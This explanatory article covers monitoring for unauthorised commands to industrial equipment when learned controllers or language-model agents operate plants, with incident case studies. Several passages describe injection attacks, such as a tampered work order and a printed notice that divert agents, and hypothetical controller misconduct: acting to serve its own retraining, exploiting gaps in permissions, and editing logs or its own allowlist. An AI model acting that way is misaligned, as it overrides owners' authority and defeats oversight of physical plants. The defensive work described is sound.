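# Detecting unauthorised commands to physical equipment when an AI controls an industrial plant

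## Industrial control systems and controllers that learn

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator stations that runs a physical process such as water treatment or power supply. It acts on the process by sending commands to valves, pumps, motors and circuit breakers, or to the computers that operate them. For decades, those commands came from people at consoles or from programs that engineers wrote by hand. Some now come from learned controllers, which are trained on data or by trial and error. A wrong command from any source can overflow a tank or trip a generator, so plant owners want to catch commands that come from an unauthorised source or do not fit how the plant should be behaving. Both kinds of monitoring depend on how control equipment works, especially because most of it does not check who sent a command.

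Security writers often use "operational technology" (OT) as a broader term for computers that control machinery, including those that run building heating and electronic door locks.

### The control loop

The basic unit of an industrial control system is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in a 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, the setpoint, and calculates the change needed. An actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) makes the change, the process responds, and the sensor measures again.

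*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) describes the control loop in symbols. The process has a true physical value z, which the sensor reports as a measurement y. The controller applies its control rule K to the measurement and sends the command u = K(y), which the actuator turns into a physical change v. When everything works, y matches z apart from some sensor noise, u equals K(y), and v matches u. Falsifying a sensor makes y differ from z, taking over the controller makes u differ from K(y), and a pump that keeps running after an order to stop makes v differ from u.

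K can be very simple. In the room-sized water treatment plant where Urbina and colleagues ran their experiments, one controller controls acidity by starting a pump that doses hydrochloric acid when the pH reading rises above 7.05, and stopping it when the reading falls below 6.95. The pH responds late, with a lag that they estimated at 35 time steps after the pump starts and 20 after it stops. In normal operation the pH therefore swings well outside these limits, so judging whether a reading is abnormal requires knowledge of the process as well as K.

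### PLCs, supervisory software and the Purdue levels

The controller in many of these loops is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensor inputs, runs its program, and sets its outputs to the actuators. Engineers call each pass a scan, and it typically takes milliseconds. A command from elsewhere on the network usually changes a value in the PLC's memory, such as a setpoint or a bit that means "open", rather than going straight to a valve. The program reads that value on the next scan, usually without any information about where it came from.

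Supervisory software sits above the PLCs. For equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines and power lines, this software is a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. A single site such as a refinery more often has a distributed control system. In NIST's worked example of SCADA, a control server polls the field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as required. Loops can be nested in this way, with a slow supervisory loop supplying the setpoint for a fast one beneath it.

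Operators watch the process and change setpoints from an operator station. Engineers write the PLC's program and load it from an engineering station, so they can use that station to replace K itself as well as the numbers K works on. Many systems also have a standby server, or a whole backup control centre, that takes over if the primary fails. Four or five machines may therefore legitimately send commands to a single PLC, and one of them may send nothing for months. Some plants add a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Traditionally it had no connection to the rest of the control system, but NIST notes that some modern designs exchange data with it.

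Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, sets typical uses of AI beside each level:

| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot local anomalies or balance loads |
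| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator stations | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian that stores past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow and data analysis |

NIST advises owners to allow network connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect to a PLC at level 1. This reduces the number of machines that can reach the PLC, but it does little to distinguish between those that still can, because the firewalls are between zones and an intruder already inside a zone can move around within it.

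### Why a device accepts any well-formed command

The programmable logic controller (PLC) does not distinguish authorised commands from unauthorised ones either. Peterson (2025), in *OT is the Venice of security infrastructure*, estimates that more than 90% of the protocols for communicating with PLCs and similar devices are insecure by design. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a survey result, but it is not disputed that the designers deliberately left out cryptographic proof of a message's source or contents. A PLC will therefore accept a properly formatted command from any device that can reach it over the network. Peterson notes that the sender can tamper with the process only through the PLC's existing inputs and outputs, so an intruder who reaches a PLC wired only to one valve can control only that valve.

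Urbina and colleagues inserted their own device into the network ring between a PLC and its field equipment. The ring ran an unauthenticated implementation of the EtherNet/IP protocol, so they could alter the pH readings sent to the PLC and the pump commands it sent back. MITRE's *TID-406*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, gives examples from outside the laboratory. A teenager in Poland programmed a remote control with the commands that move track junctions and used it to move them. The malware toolkit INCONTROLLER can write values into the memory registers of Schneider PLCs using the common Modbus protocol.

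Secure versions of these protocols have existed since the early 2000s. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports on CISA's interviews with owners and operators in five sectors about why so few use them. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Certain electrical protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators worry that a slow processor would miss that limit if it also had to handle cryptographic signatures. A device might also drop a safety-critical message because a certificate had expired. A signature alone authenticates the sender and leaves the traffic readable, but many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would interfere with monitoring and troubleshooting. A cheaper option is to authenticate traffic at a gateway in front of the old equipment,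 although commands between the gateway and the equipment remain unauthenticated.

Replacing the equipment will not solve the problem soon either. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes equipment with lifecycles of decades. A plant may well replace its learned controller several times while keeping the same underlying PLCs and protocols.

### Where a learned controller can sit

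In its most limited role, as an adviser, an AI model reads plant data and recommends an action, and a person at the operator station decides whether to send the command. Nothing changes for the PLC, because the command still comes from the same station.

A learned controller can also change setpoints and leave the fast loops unchanged. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ran a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a controllable heat store. Every 180 seconds, the controller sets each heat producer to off or one of two fixed setpoints, and sets the store to charge, idle or discharge. There are 81 possible combinations, but a further rule blocks some of them so that the heat and power units run for at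 least three hours at a time. The controller's choice goes through an interface on the PLC and overwrites the plant's ordinary rule-based control, while the PLC's local program continues to sequence the pumps and valves.

The Darmstadt plant also has a simpler, tested, rule-based fallback controller that takes over when the learned controller is no longer trusted. In production mode, this happens if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C. The learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. Control of the equipment can therefore switch in either direction without anyone approving it at the time.

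In the third position, the learned controller drives the actuators directly, so its output is u. It is often hard to tell from published accounts whether a controller does this or adjusts setpoints. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the control-system maker Yokogawa has deployed several coordinated learned controllers to run acid gas removal, which strips corrosive gases out of natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes this as direct and autonomous control, but Yokogawa also integrated the controllers with its existing production control system to keep the plant's safety functions.

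An AI that writes K fits none of these positions. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) presents a language-model workflow from the equipment maker ABB that turns written requirements into graphical control logic. On 65 test cases, it produced 98.6% of the connections in the control strategies correctly without help, and ABB is building it into its commercial engineering tools. Such a system sends no commands to the plant, and the program it writes reaches the PLC by the same route as any other.

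### Reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents

The term "learned controller" covers two quite different technologies. One is a reinforcement-learning policy, a function from the state of the plant to an action, which training adjusts by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward. Its inputs are numbers such as temperatures, prices and running times, and its output is one of a set of actions that its designers fixed in advance. It need not keep learning once it is deployed. The Darmstadt policy was trained in simulation, and Lademann and colleagues leave learning on the live plant to future research because it would need methods for exploring safely. They expect that ageing equipment, new components or new energy prices may require retraining, so K can change occasionally even where it does not change continuously.

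A language-model agent reads text as well as measurements and acts by calling software tools. It can do anything those tools allow, and it may respond differently to the same input. An attacker can mislead it through the text, whereas misleading a policy that reads only numbers would require falsifying those numbers. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order that instructs an agent to open a heavily loaded power line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent then sends a well-formed command from its legitimate position on the network.

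Reinforcement learning has advanced further in controlling real plants, though unevenly. Yokogawa trained its controllers on a simulator of the Fadhili plant, then introduced them there in three phases. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gas), and about 5% less power. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* gives Yokogawa's definition of such a controller, which includes some ability to handle situations it has not met before. This ability appeals to plant managers, but it makes the controller's commands harder to check by comparing them with past ones.

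The Darmstadt results are less encouraging. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller had a lower operating cost than the rule-based one, at 7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days on the real network, it cost slightly more (8.6 against 8.3 cents), and the supply temperature fell 3.5 degrees short of its target, against 1.1 degrees under the rule-based controller. Three days from different starting conditions is weak evidence for the exact size of the gap. The learned controller's behaviour may be more informative. It left one of the heat and power units off altogether and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, which the rule-based controller did not do. According to Lademann and colleagues, most other studies of reinforcement learning for industrial energy systems were done only in simulation.

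Language-model agents are mostly at the prototype stage. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, reviewed 88 published systems and placed 75% of them between laboratory validation and demonstration. Only eight had reached or come close to operational use. Helping users was the most common purpose, making up 31% of all purposes recorded, compared with 10% for control. The literature search dates from September 2025, which is old for this field, and would miss systems that companies run but haven't published.

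Research is moving towards AI that controls equipment. *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (Xia, Jazdi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which agents interpret events on an automation system, plan production and control the operations. Rafy compares five earlier language-model systems for power grids, of which four can execute actions and one can only answer questions and draw charts.

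### The example plant

The running example is a small invented water plant with an inlet valve, an outlet pump, a PLC and a tank with a floor area of 20 square metres. The open valve lets in 2 cubic metres of water a minute, so with the pump off the level rises by 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 metres a minute. The PLC reads the level y and sends commands u to the valve and the pump to hold the level at a setpoint, such as 3 metres.

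Five machines can send commands to this PLC: an operator station, an engineering station, a primary server, a standby server and a learned controller. The learned controller acts every five minutes. With the valve open and the pump off, the tank gains 10 cubic metres of water in that time and its level rises half a metre, so a single wrong command from the learned controller can have that effect before the controller acts again.

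The plant's protocol has no authentication. A message to open the inlet valve may carry the sender's network address, but the PLC does not check the address, and a sender can forge it. The PLC will therefore open the valve whether the command comes from the operator, the learned controller, or a laptop someone has plugged into the network cabinet.

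## What makes a command to equipment unauthorised

The PLC in the example plant opens its inlet valve for anyone who sends the command, so the valve's movement isn't evidence that the sender had the authority to move it. That authority comes from the plant's owner, or from someone the owner has delegated it to, and it usually covers much less than the equipment can do. An operator may be allowed to change the tank's setpoint but not the PLC's program, and a contractor may be allowed to run the pump only on the morning of a repair.

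### The six elements of authorisation

A command c is a tuple of six elements: the source that sends it, the target equipment, the function it requests, the value, the time and the purpose. The owner's permissions define a set A of such tuples, and c is authorised exactly when c ∈ A. Unauthorised actuation is any change that an actuator makes in response to a command outside A.

The elements of a command, such as the person sending it and the function it uses, have to be checked in combination. If an operator may change setpoints and an engineer may load programs, separate lists of approved people and approved functions would also let the operator load a program.

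Suppose the owner gives the learned controller permission to change the tank's level setpoint to anything from 2 to 4 metres, while the plant is in automatic mode, to keep up with the town's demand for water. A command can then fail on any of the six elements:

| Element | A command that fails on it |
|---|---|
| Source | A laptop in the network cabinet sends the setpoint change |
| Target | The learned controller sends a command to the outlet pump |
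| Function | The learned controller changes the high-level alarm limit instead of the setpoint |
| Value | The learned controller asks for 4.5 metres |
| Time | The learned controller changes the setpoint while the plant is in manual mode and a crew is cleaning the tank |
| Purpose | The learned controller raises the setpoint to gather data for its own retraining |

A network monitor can read a command's target, function and value from the message and take the time from its own clock. The message includes at most a claimed source, which a sender can forge on this plant's protocol, and no information about purpose. To check purpose, the monitor needs another record, such as a work order. It may also need one to check timing, because a command sent after the owner withdrew approval looks the same as one sent while the approval was current.

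Existing products and guidance cover parts of this relation. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes "area of responsibility" limits, which let one workstation operate only the eastern circuit breakers and another only the western ones. Some vendors tie the limit to the user, some to the workstation, and some to the combination of the two.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Unauthorized Command Message* (2025) goes further, with alert rules that cover source, target, function, an approved time window and a matching change-control record, which is a reasonable substitute for knowing the command's purpose. However, the rules raise an alert only if the source lacks authority for that target and function and the command also either falls outside the window or has no matching record. An engineer who sends a permitted type of command on the wrong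 day would therefore trigger no alert, although the command is unauthorised. The rules are probably written this way to limit false alarms, since they also suppress alerts during approved maintenance, failover and recovery.

### Anomalous, unsafe and mistaken commands, and faults

A command can be anomalous or unsafe whether or not anyone gave permission for it. An anomalous command departs from the baseline, which is the record or model of normal behaviour. An unsafe command would move the plant towards a hazardous state.

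A command is mistaken when someone entitled to operate the equipment misreads the situation or mistypes. If an operator with the same 2-to-4-metre limit enters 3.8 metres instead of 3.3, the command is mistaken but authorised, whereas entering 33 would also be unauthorised because it is outside the limit.

An unauthorised command is one that should never have reached the equipment, even if the equipment works perfectly. It differs from a fault, such as a stuck valve or a drifting sensor, which can occur without a wrong command.

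Definitions in use sometimes blur these categories. An archived version of MITRE ATT&CK's *Unauthorized Command Message* describes such messages as telling equipment to act outside its intended function, or without the logical preconditions for that function. This definition fits an example in MITRE ATT&CK's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), in which intruders set off tornado sirens across Dallas when no tornado was coming. But a city also sounds its sirens without a tornado when it tests them, and nobody would call the test unauthorised.

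Engineers mistake faults for unauthorised commands and vice versa. The SANS team was privately sceptical when Ukraine's government blamed hackers for power cuts in 2015, because plant owners often blame reliability problems on unrelated malware found on the network. In Maroochy Shire, Australia, engineers spent weeks looking for a fault while a person was sending unauthorised commands.

### What source checks and behaviour checks can detect

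A source check compares the sender with a list of those permitted to send the command. A behaviour check compares the command, or the plant's response to it, with what normally happens. The table shows what each would detect in the tank plant.

| | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The learned controller raises the setpoint from 3.0 to 3.2 metres before the morning peak, as on most days. *Neither check raises an alarm.* | The learned controller raises the setpoint to 3.9 metres overnight, which is within its limits but which it has never done before. *Only the behaviour check raises an alarm, and it is a false one.* |
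| **Unauthorised** | A laptop opens the inlet valve when the tank is low, just as the PLC was about to. *Only the source check can detect it.* | A laptop opens the inlet valve with the level already at 4 metres and the pump off. *Both checks can detect it.* |

The source check detects the two unauthorised cases only because the commands come from senders that are not permitted, and only if the laptop does not forge a permitted address. If the learned controller changed the setpoint during tank cleaning, the check would pass the command because the controller is on the list of permitted senders.

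Much of anomaly detection rests on the assumption that unauthorised commands will be unexpected. CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, describes the classic model, which Denning proposed in 1987 and which assumes that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally. If that were always true, a good enough behaviour check would make source checks unnecessary. The assumption is sensible for an intruder in a hurry, but one who knows the plant's routine can send commands that fit it. A learned controller that keeps finding new strategies also issues more and more commands that are authorised but unexpected.

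### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire's sewerage system in Queensland had 142 pumping stations, which exchanged messages with a central computer by radio. Vitek Boden had been a site supervisor for the contractor that installed the system, and the council had turned him down for a job. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes how he drove around the area with a stolen station computer, a laptop and a two-way radio. He used the contractor's configuration software to send commands under the addresses of real pumping stations. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer.

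The commands were well formed and used functions that the stations were built to perform. They were unauthorised because their source, Boden, had no right to send them. Some of the same configuration changes would presumably have been authorised a few months earlier, when he was supervising the installation.

At first the engineers blamed installation errors. They reinstalled the software, but the settings kept changing. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system had no logging when the faults began in late January, and the contractor confirmed human intervention only on 16 March, after it started recording the radio traffic. Ten days later, a pumping station overflowed. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped in all.

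The investigator, Mr Yager, improvised a check on the source of messages. False messages were arriving from address 14, so he changed the real station 14's address to 3, and any later message from 14 had to be false. This excluded the false messages for a short time, until the intruder switched to address 1. Checking addresses alone was not enough because the intruder could choose which address to use.

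At the trial, Boden's defence pointed to three sets of identical messages, sent on one day from addresses 000, 099 and 004, to argue that something other than an intruder could have caused them. Yager testified that maintenance staff had sent the messages from 000 and 099, and that a different person had sent those from 004. Another engineer thought the staff had been trying to repair the damage. If both were right, the same content was authorised from two addresses and unauthorised from the third, and nobody could have told the messages apart by inspecting their content.

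The court also treated permission as the issue. Queensland Judgments lists 26 counts of using a restricted computer without consent and with intent to cause harm. The appeal court set aside six of the convictions but left the two-year sentence in place.

### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within about half an hour, cutting power to roughly 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on interviews with company staff, reports that the intruders operated the breakers remotely and had probably obtained legitimate credentials beforehand. SANS and E-ISAC found that the intruders opened the breakers from the companies' own operator stations and locked the operators out. They used malware to get in and to delay repairs, but not to open the breakers.

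Here the messages came from legitimate machines, so a list of approved machines would have let them through. Their source was still unauthorised if "source" means the person or program that decides to send the command rather than the computer that transmits it. A network monitor can usually identify only the computer. SANS and E-ISAC suggest requiring the operator to confirm a command. They also suggest area-of-responsibility limits, which would have confined an intruder at one workstation to that workstation's breakers.

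A behaviour check would have had a better chance of detecting the commands, because opening breakers at dozens of substations in one afternoon is unusual, even though opening one is routine. MITRE ATT&CK's rules include a time window for detecting many critical outputs changing together, but some customers would already have lost power by the time a check detected that pattern.

### Safe actions that nobody approved

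The tampered work order in Rafy's *TwinGridShield* is harder to classify because it misleads an agent that is a legitimate source with permission to open power lines. The command's purpose makes it unauthorised, because the owner gave the agent permission to carry out genuine work orders and nobody with authority asked for this one.

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, study the same problem in robots that a language model directs. In their example, a hospital operator tells a robot to take medicine to nurse station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that redirects deliveries to station 103, and the model changes the plan. The new route is free of collisions, so a safety check passes it, but the operator approved only station 101. Even if station 101 has closed, the notice has no authority to change the delivery, and the robot should ask the operator for a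 new instruction.

One system puts two gates between the model and the robot. The authorisation gate checks each action against a mission that the operator has confirmed and cryptographically signed. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, numerical limits and an expiry time, and the gate rejects any action outside those terms. Text from cameras or retrieved documents can influence the model's plan but cannot change the mission. The safety gate separately checks whether the action is physically acceptable in the robot's current state, and the robot acts only if both gates accept the action.

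The mission also contains a plain-language description of the task, but the gate does not use it to decide whether to allow a command. The gate enforces the purpose indirectly, through limits on the mission's other elements. A work order to drain the tank for a sensor inspection would likewise become permission to run the outlet pump between 9 and 11 on a given morning, until the level reaches 2 metres.

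Chepuri and Srivastava's notation shows why a safety check cannot also determine whether an action is authorised. They write safety as a function S(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is safe in state s. An action is authorised if a ∈ Π_M(s, t), where Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M permits in state s at time t. S does not depend on the mission. If one mission permits an action in a given state and another does not, S has the same value in both cases, and a check based on S alone will be wrong about one of them. A more accurate physical model would not help, because it would still lack information about the mission.

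The first test of the gates used 11 hand-written unauthorised actions. The safety gate alone let all 11 through. With both gates in place, the system blocked all 11 and still accepted seven legitimate actions. Because the 11 were chosen to be physically safe, the test shows that a safety gate can miss unauthorised actions, but not how often that would matter.

They then ran 240 trials that used misleading content to try to divert one of two small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 trials (23 of 120 for Claude and 86 of 120 for Qwen), and the authorisation gate rejected all 109. The difference between the models is a good reason not to rely on a model's own resistance. The gate's perfect score is not very surprising, because the gate compares each action with a fixed list. The tests did not use a simulator or a physical robot,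 so they did not cover errors in sensing where the robot is or in translating its actions for the gate.

### New strategies and emergencies

A new, efficient strategy is authorised if it stays within the permission. Suppose the learned controller fills the tank to 3.9 metres at night, when electricity is cheap, and lets it fall to 2.1 metres by evening while still meeting demand. Every setpoint is within the 2-to-4-metre range, so the commands are authorised even if operators find them alarming. The Darmstadt case was similar. The learned controller there left one heat and power unit off altogether, but "off" was one of the settings its designers had given it.

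Written permissions leave things out. In an early AuthGuard-R run, the gate accepted an unwanted return to base because the mission omitted the intended condition that the battery be low. Once Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A controller trained to maximise a reward may well find omissions of this kind, and the owner of the tank plant might realise only afterwards that the permission was not meant to allow an overnight swing of almost 2 metres. Those commands would still have been authorised when the controller sent them, so the remedy is to change the permission.

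In an emergency, an unauthorised command can be the right one. If the level is rising past 4 metres and the operator station has frozen, an operator might close the inlet valve from the engineering station, which has no permission to command it. A gate that refused the command could cause an overflow.

Chepuri and Srivastava deal with this by authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or moving to a marked safe position, each under narrow conditions. The tank's owner could similarly let any of the five machines close the inlet valve whenever the level is above 4 metres. This covers foreseen emergencies, but an intruder who can falsify the level reading can then close the valve with apparent authority and cut off the tank's supply. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, management can excuse the operator afterwards, but that is too late to help a monitor judge the command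 when it is sent.

### The case for judging by physical outcome

A plant engineer might reply that a delivery robot is a poor guide to a water plant, because a delivery must get the right package to the right room, whereas the town mostly needs the tank not to overflow or run dry. On this view, the owner should spend the money on checking what a command would do before the PLC carries it out. Such a check works without identifying the sender, so it protects against intruders, mistaken operators and badly trained controllers. CISA's advice after the Ukrainian attack supports this view, since it says owners should plan for safe operation or shutdown on the assumption that the control system is actively working against them.

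If the owner of the tank plant could afford only one protection, a hard limit on the water level would probably prevent more harm than a list of authorised senders. The limit would also stop an authorised operator from flooding the site by mistake, which no authorisation check can do.

Authorisation checks still seem necessary alongside checks on outcomes, partly because they can give early warning of an attack. SANS and E-ISAC note that intruders who are learning a system may send test commands with no intention of disrupting it. A check on outcomes would pass these commands because they do no harm, and the owner would miss the chance to find the intruder before a serious attempt.

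A safety model cannot replace a check on authorisation, because authorised and unauthorised commands can have the same physical outcome. Opening a breaker is often safe for the equipment, and a utility that plans an outage for maintenance opens the same breakers as an intruder would. If the safety model treated every loss of supply as unsafe, it would block the maintenance too. To allow the maintenance, it would have to check whether the utility had approved the outage, which is a check on authorisation.

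## Allowlists of command sources

The simplest check on authorisation is an allowlist, which specifies which sources may send which commands to which equipment. Software compares each message with the list and refuses or reports any that the list doesn't allow. Since the tank plant's PLC does not check senders, the owner has to put the list in a firewall in front of the PLC or in a monitor that receives a copy of the network traffic.

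### How the check works

The software takes each message through four steps:

1. It decodes the message to find the requested function (such as reading a value, writing one or loading a program), the address in the PLC's memory and any value to write there.
2. It identifies the sender. On the tank plant's protocol, the only evidence is the network address in the message.
3. It looks for a row in the list that matches the sender, target, function and address together.
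4. If a row matches, it lets the message through. If none does, it blocks the message or raises an alarm.

Only a device that the traffic passes through can block a message. Monitors usually work on a copy of the traffic, taken from a spare port on a network switch or a tap on the cable. Blocking gives more protection than monitoring, but it makes errors in the list more harmful. MITRE ATT&CK's *Filter Network Traffic* (2019) warns that a list must be accurate enough not to block valid messages. A filter that wrongly blocked an order to close the tank's inlet valve could cause an overflow.

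Some allowlists work without decoding the messages. MITRE ATT&CK separates network allowlists, which cover properties of a connection such as its addresses and port, from allowlists that work on the industrial protocol itself. A machine using Modbus, for instance, can read a water level and open a valve over the same connection, so a list of permitted connections would allow both or neither.

If an owner cannot define all acceptable traffic, MITRE suggests a denylist of known harmful messages, such as commands to shut down a device. A denylist is easier to write, but it lets through any harmful message that isn't on it.

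### A list for the tank plant

The target is the PLC in every row of this list, so the table leaves it out.

| Row | Source | Function | Address in the PLC | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator station | Write | Level setpoint | 2 to 4 metres |
| 2 | Operator station | Write | Inlet valve, outlet pump | Manual mode |
| 3 | Engineering station | Load program | Program memory | Open work order |
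| 4 | Primary server | Write | Level setpoint | 2 to 4 metres |
| 5 | Standby server | Write | Level setpoint | 2 to 4 metres, primary server down |
| 6 | Learned controller | Write | Level setpoint | 2 to 4 metres, automatic mode |

If the learned controller writes 3.2 metres to the level setpoint while the plant is in automatic mode, the command matches row 6 and the filter lets it through.

The learned controller then sends a command to start the outlet pump. The controller is an approved source, but no row gives it access to the pump, so the filter blocks the command. A list that named approved machines but not functions and addresses would have let this command through.

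Next, staff test the backup arrangements, and the standby server writes a setpoint of 3.5 metres while the primary server is still running. The plant manager approved the test, but nobody updated row 5, so the filter rejects an authorised command.

Finally, someone plugs a laptop into the network cabinet while the plant is in manual mode, gives it the operator station's address and sends a command to open the inlet valve. The command matches row 2, so it goes through. If the laptop had used its own address, the command would not have matched any row.

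Most of the conditions depend on information that is not in the message. The filter must read the plant's mode from the PLC, check whether the primary server is down and look up work orders. An error in any of this information can change the filter's decision.

### MITRE's alert rules

MITRE ATT&CK's detection strategy for unauthorised command messages, revised in October 2026, applies the same idea to logs and network traffic through three rules, called analytics. The Windows rule detects commands to physical outputs from any program other than the recognised control application. The Linux rule detects commands from a user account that does not belong to that application. The third rule covers messages arriving at a field device, and detects commands to safety-critical outputs that come from a server not on the approved list and match neither a scheduled action nor one that an operator has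 acknowledged.

Each owner has to supply three settings: the network addresses of approved servers, the safety-critical output addresses in each device, and the rapid-toggle window, which is the period within which the monitor treats changes to several critical outputs as one coordinated event. An owner who listed only the tank's valve and pump as critical outputs could miss a laptop that wrote a false level setpoint, so the list of output addresses should also include the setpoint's address.

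The rules suppress alerts about approved work only if the activity "fully matches" the approved procedure. If the work order for the backup test names the standby server and the level setpoint, the monitor can ignore the 3.5-metre command but still raise an alarm if the standby server starts the pump. Muting every alarm about the standby server until noon would be simpler, but it would also hide the alarm about the pump.

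Where the data are available, the rules also require evidence that the command affected the device or the process. This should reduce false alarms, but the inlet valve may already be open when the alarm comes, and an intruder's failed attempt may raise no alarm.

### Industroyer2

MITRE cites Industroyer2 as the precedent for the field-device rule. The hacking group Sandworm aimed this malware at high-voltage substations in Ukraine in April 2022. The security company ESET analysed it with Ukraine's response team, and ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) describes a single Windows program that contained the network addresses of eight devices. The malware sent commands over IEC-104, a protocol for controlling power equipment. Before connecting, it stopped a legitimate program that the utility used in daily operations and renamed that program's file to prevent an automatic restart.

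Accounts differ on whether the malware ran. ESET's timeline lists its execution at 16:10 UTC on 8 April, but MITRE ATT&CK's *Industroyer2* (2023) records that defenders discovered it before deployment and that it had no impact.

Netresec's *Industroyer2 IEC-104 Analysis* (2022) gives command timings that show how the rapid-toggle window would work. Netresec ran a related sample against a simulated device. The sample targeted 68 outputs at three stations and would attack all three stations in parallel. At each station it paused for about three seconds between outputs and always followed the same order, whatever the device replied.

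A one-second window would therefore contain no more than one command per station. If the monitor raised an alarm at five changes within 15 seconds at any one station, the alarm would come after about 12 seconds, when the malware had sent about 15 commands across the three stations. If the monitor counted changes at all the stations together, the alarm would come after about three seconds.

The approved-server list might well have missed Industroyer2. The malware stopped a program that the utility used every day, so it was probably running on a machine that legitimately controlled substations and whose address would have been on the list. MITRE's Windows rule would have had a better chance, because even on that machine the malware was not the recognised control application. However, the rule needs logs from the machine, and the attackers scheduled a disk wiper to run there ten minutes after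 Industroyer2, so the logs would have had to reach another computer before then.

### Ways of identifying a source

A monitor can identify the source of a command by several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | What it identifies | How an unauthorised command can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A machine | An intruder forges the address |
| Software process | A program on a machine | An intruder uses the plant's own control software |
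| User account | A login | An intruder steals the password, or several people share it |
| Cryptographic key | Whoever holds the key | An intruder takes over the machine that holds it |

Intruders have used legitimate control software in at least two recent campaigns. According to MITRE ATT&CK, Sandworm attacked Ukraine's grid again in 2022 by sending commands through a programming interface of MicroSCADA, a supervisory product. In the 2026 Iranian Water Campaign, a group called CyberAv3ngers sent commands to PLCs with the manufacturers' programming software, including products from Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens. A check for unrecognised programs would not detect such commands if the intruder sent them from a machine where that software was allowed.

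A user account should identify who sent a command more precisely than the machine it came from, but control room operators often share one account. In its 2026 guide, CISA accepts shared accounts on existing systems and recommends physical controls and procedures for departing staff. For remote access, it strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that serves as the only way in. The jump host can require a second proof of identity even when the equipment behind it cannot.

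Cryptographic signatures are the best defence against forged addresses, but they do not show who is using the machine. In the 2015 Ukrainian attack, the intruders sent commands through the operator stations, so if the stations had signed their messages, the intruders' commands would have carried valid signatures.

For plants without authentication, CISA suggests monitoring the intervals between messages, because unusually frequent messages that appear to come from one machine may mean that another is impersonating it. The tank's learned controller acts every five minutes, so two commands from its address within one minute would be suspicious. An intruder could avoid detection by first stopping the real sender, as Industroyer2 did with the utility's program.

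### A separate identity for the learned controller

A learned controller often reaches the PLC through the plant's existing software. If the tank plant's controller sent its setpoints from the operator station under the operators' account, the filter could not distinguish its commands from theirs. Row 2 would then also allow the controller to open the inlet valve in manual mode, which the owner never agreed to.

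A shared account would also make the log less useful. If the tank fills to 3.9 metres overnight, the owner will want to know whether an operator or the learned controller raised the setpoint. An operator's mistake might call for a conversation, while an odd choice by the controller might call for a narrower permission or retraining. The log would show only that the change came from the operator station.

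The learned controller needs an identity that nothing else uses and a log entry for every command it sends. Each entry should include the model version, because retraining can change the controller's behaviour while its address and key stay the same. It should also include the readings the model received, so engineers can later run the same version on the same inputs.

A fallback controller also needs its own identity. In the Darmstadt heating network, control passes automatically between the learned controller and the rule-based one, and if they shared an identity, it would be unclear which one sent a command. With a language-model agent, the tool that transmits the command should pass on the agent's identity and the work order number. Otherwise, the log will identify only the tool.

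Allowlist checks are unreliable if the learned controller can edit the log or extend its own permissions by changing the list. CISA advises sending recordings of privileged sessions out of the control network over a link that allows no control in the other direction, and the same advice applies to the log.

### Lists from engineers and lists from traffic

Engineers can write an allowlist from their knowledge of the plant. *Flow whitelisting in SCADA networks* (Barbosa, Sadre and Pras, 2013) points out that this knowledge is rarely complete, partly because suppliers use proprietary protocols. Engineers may also forget a backup server or a rare remote login.

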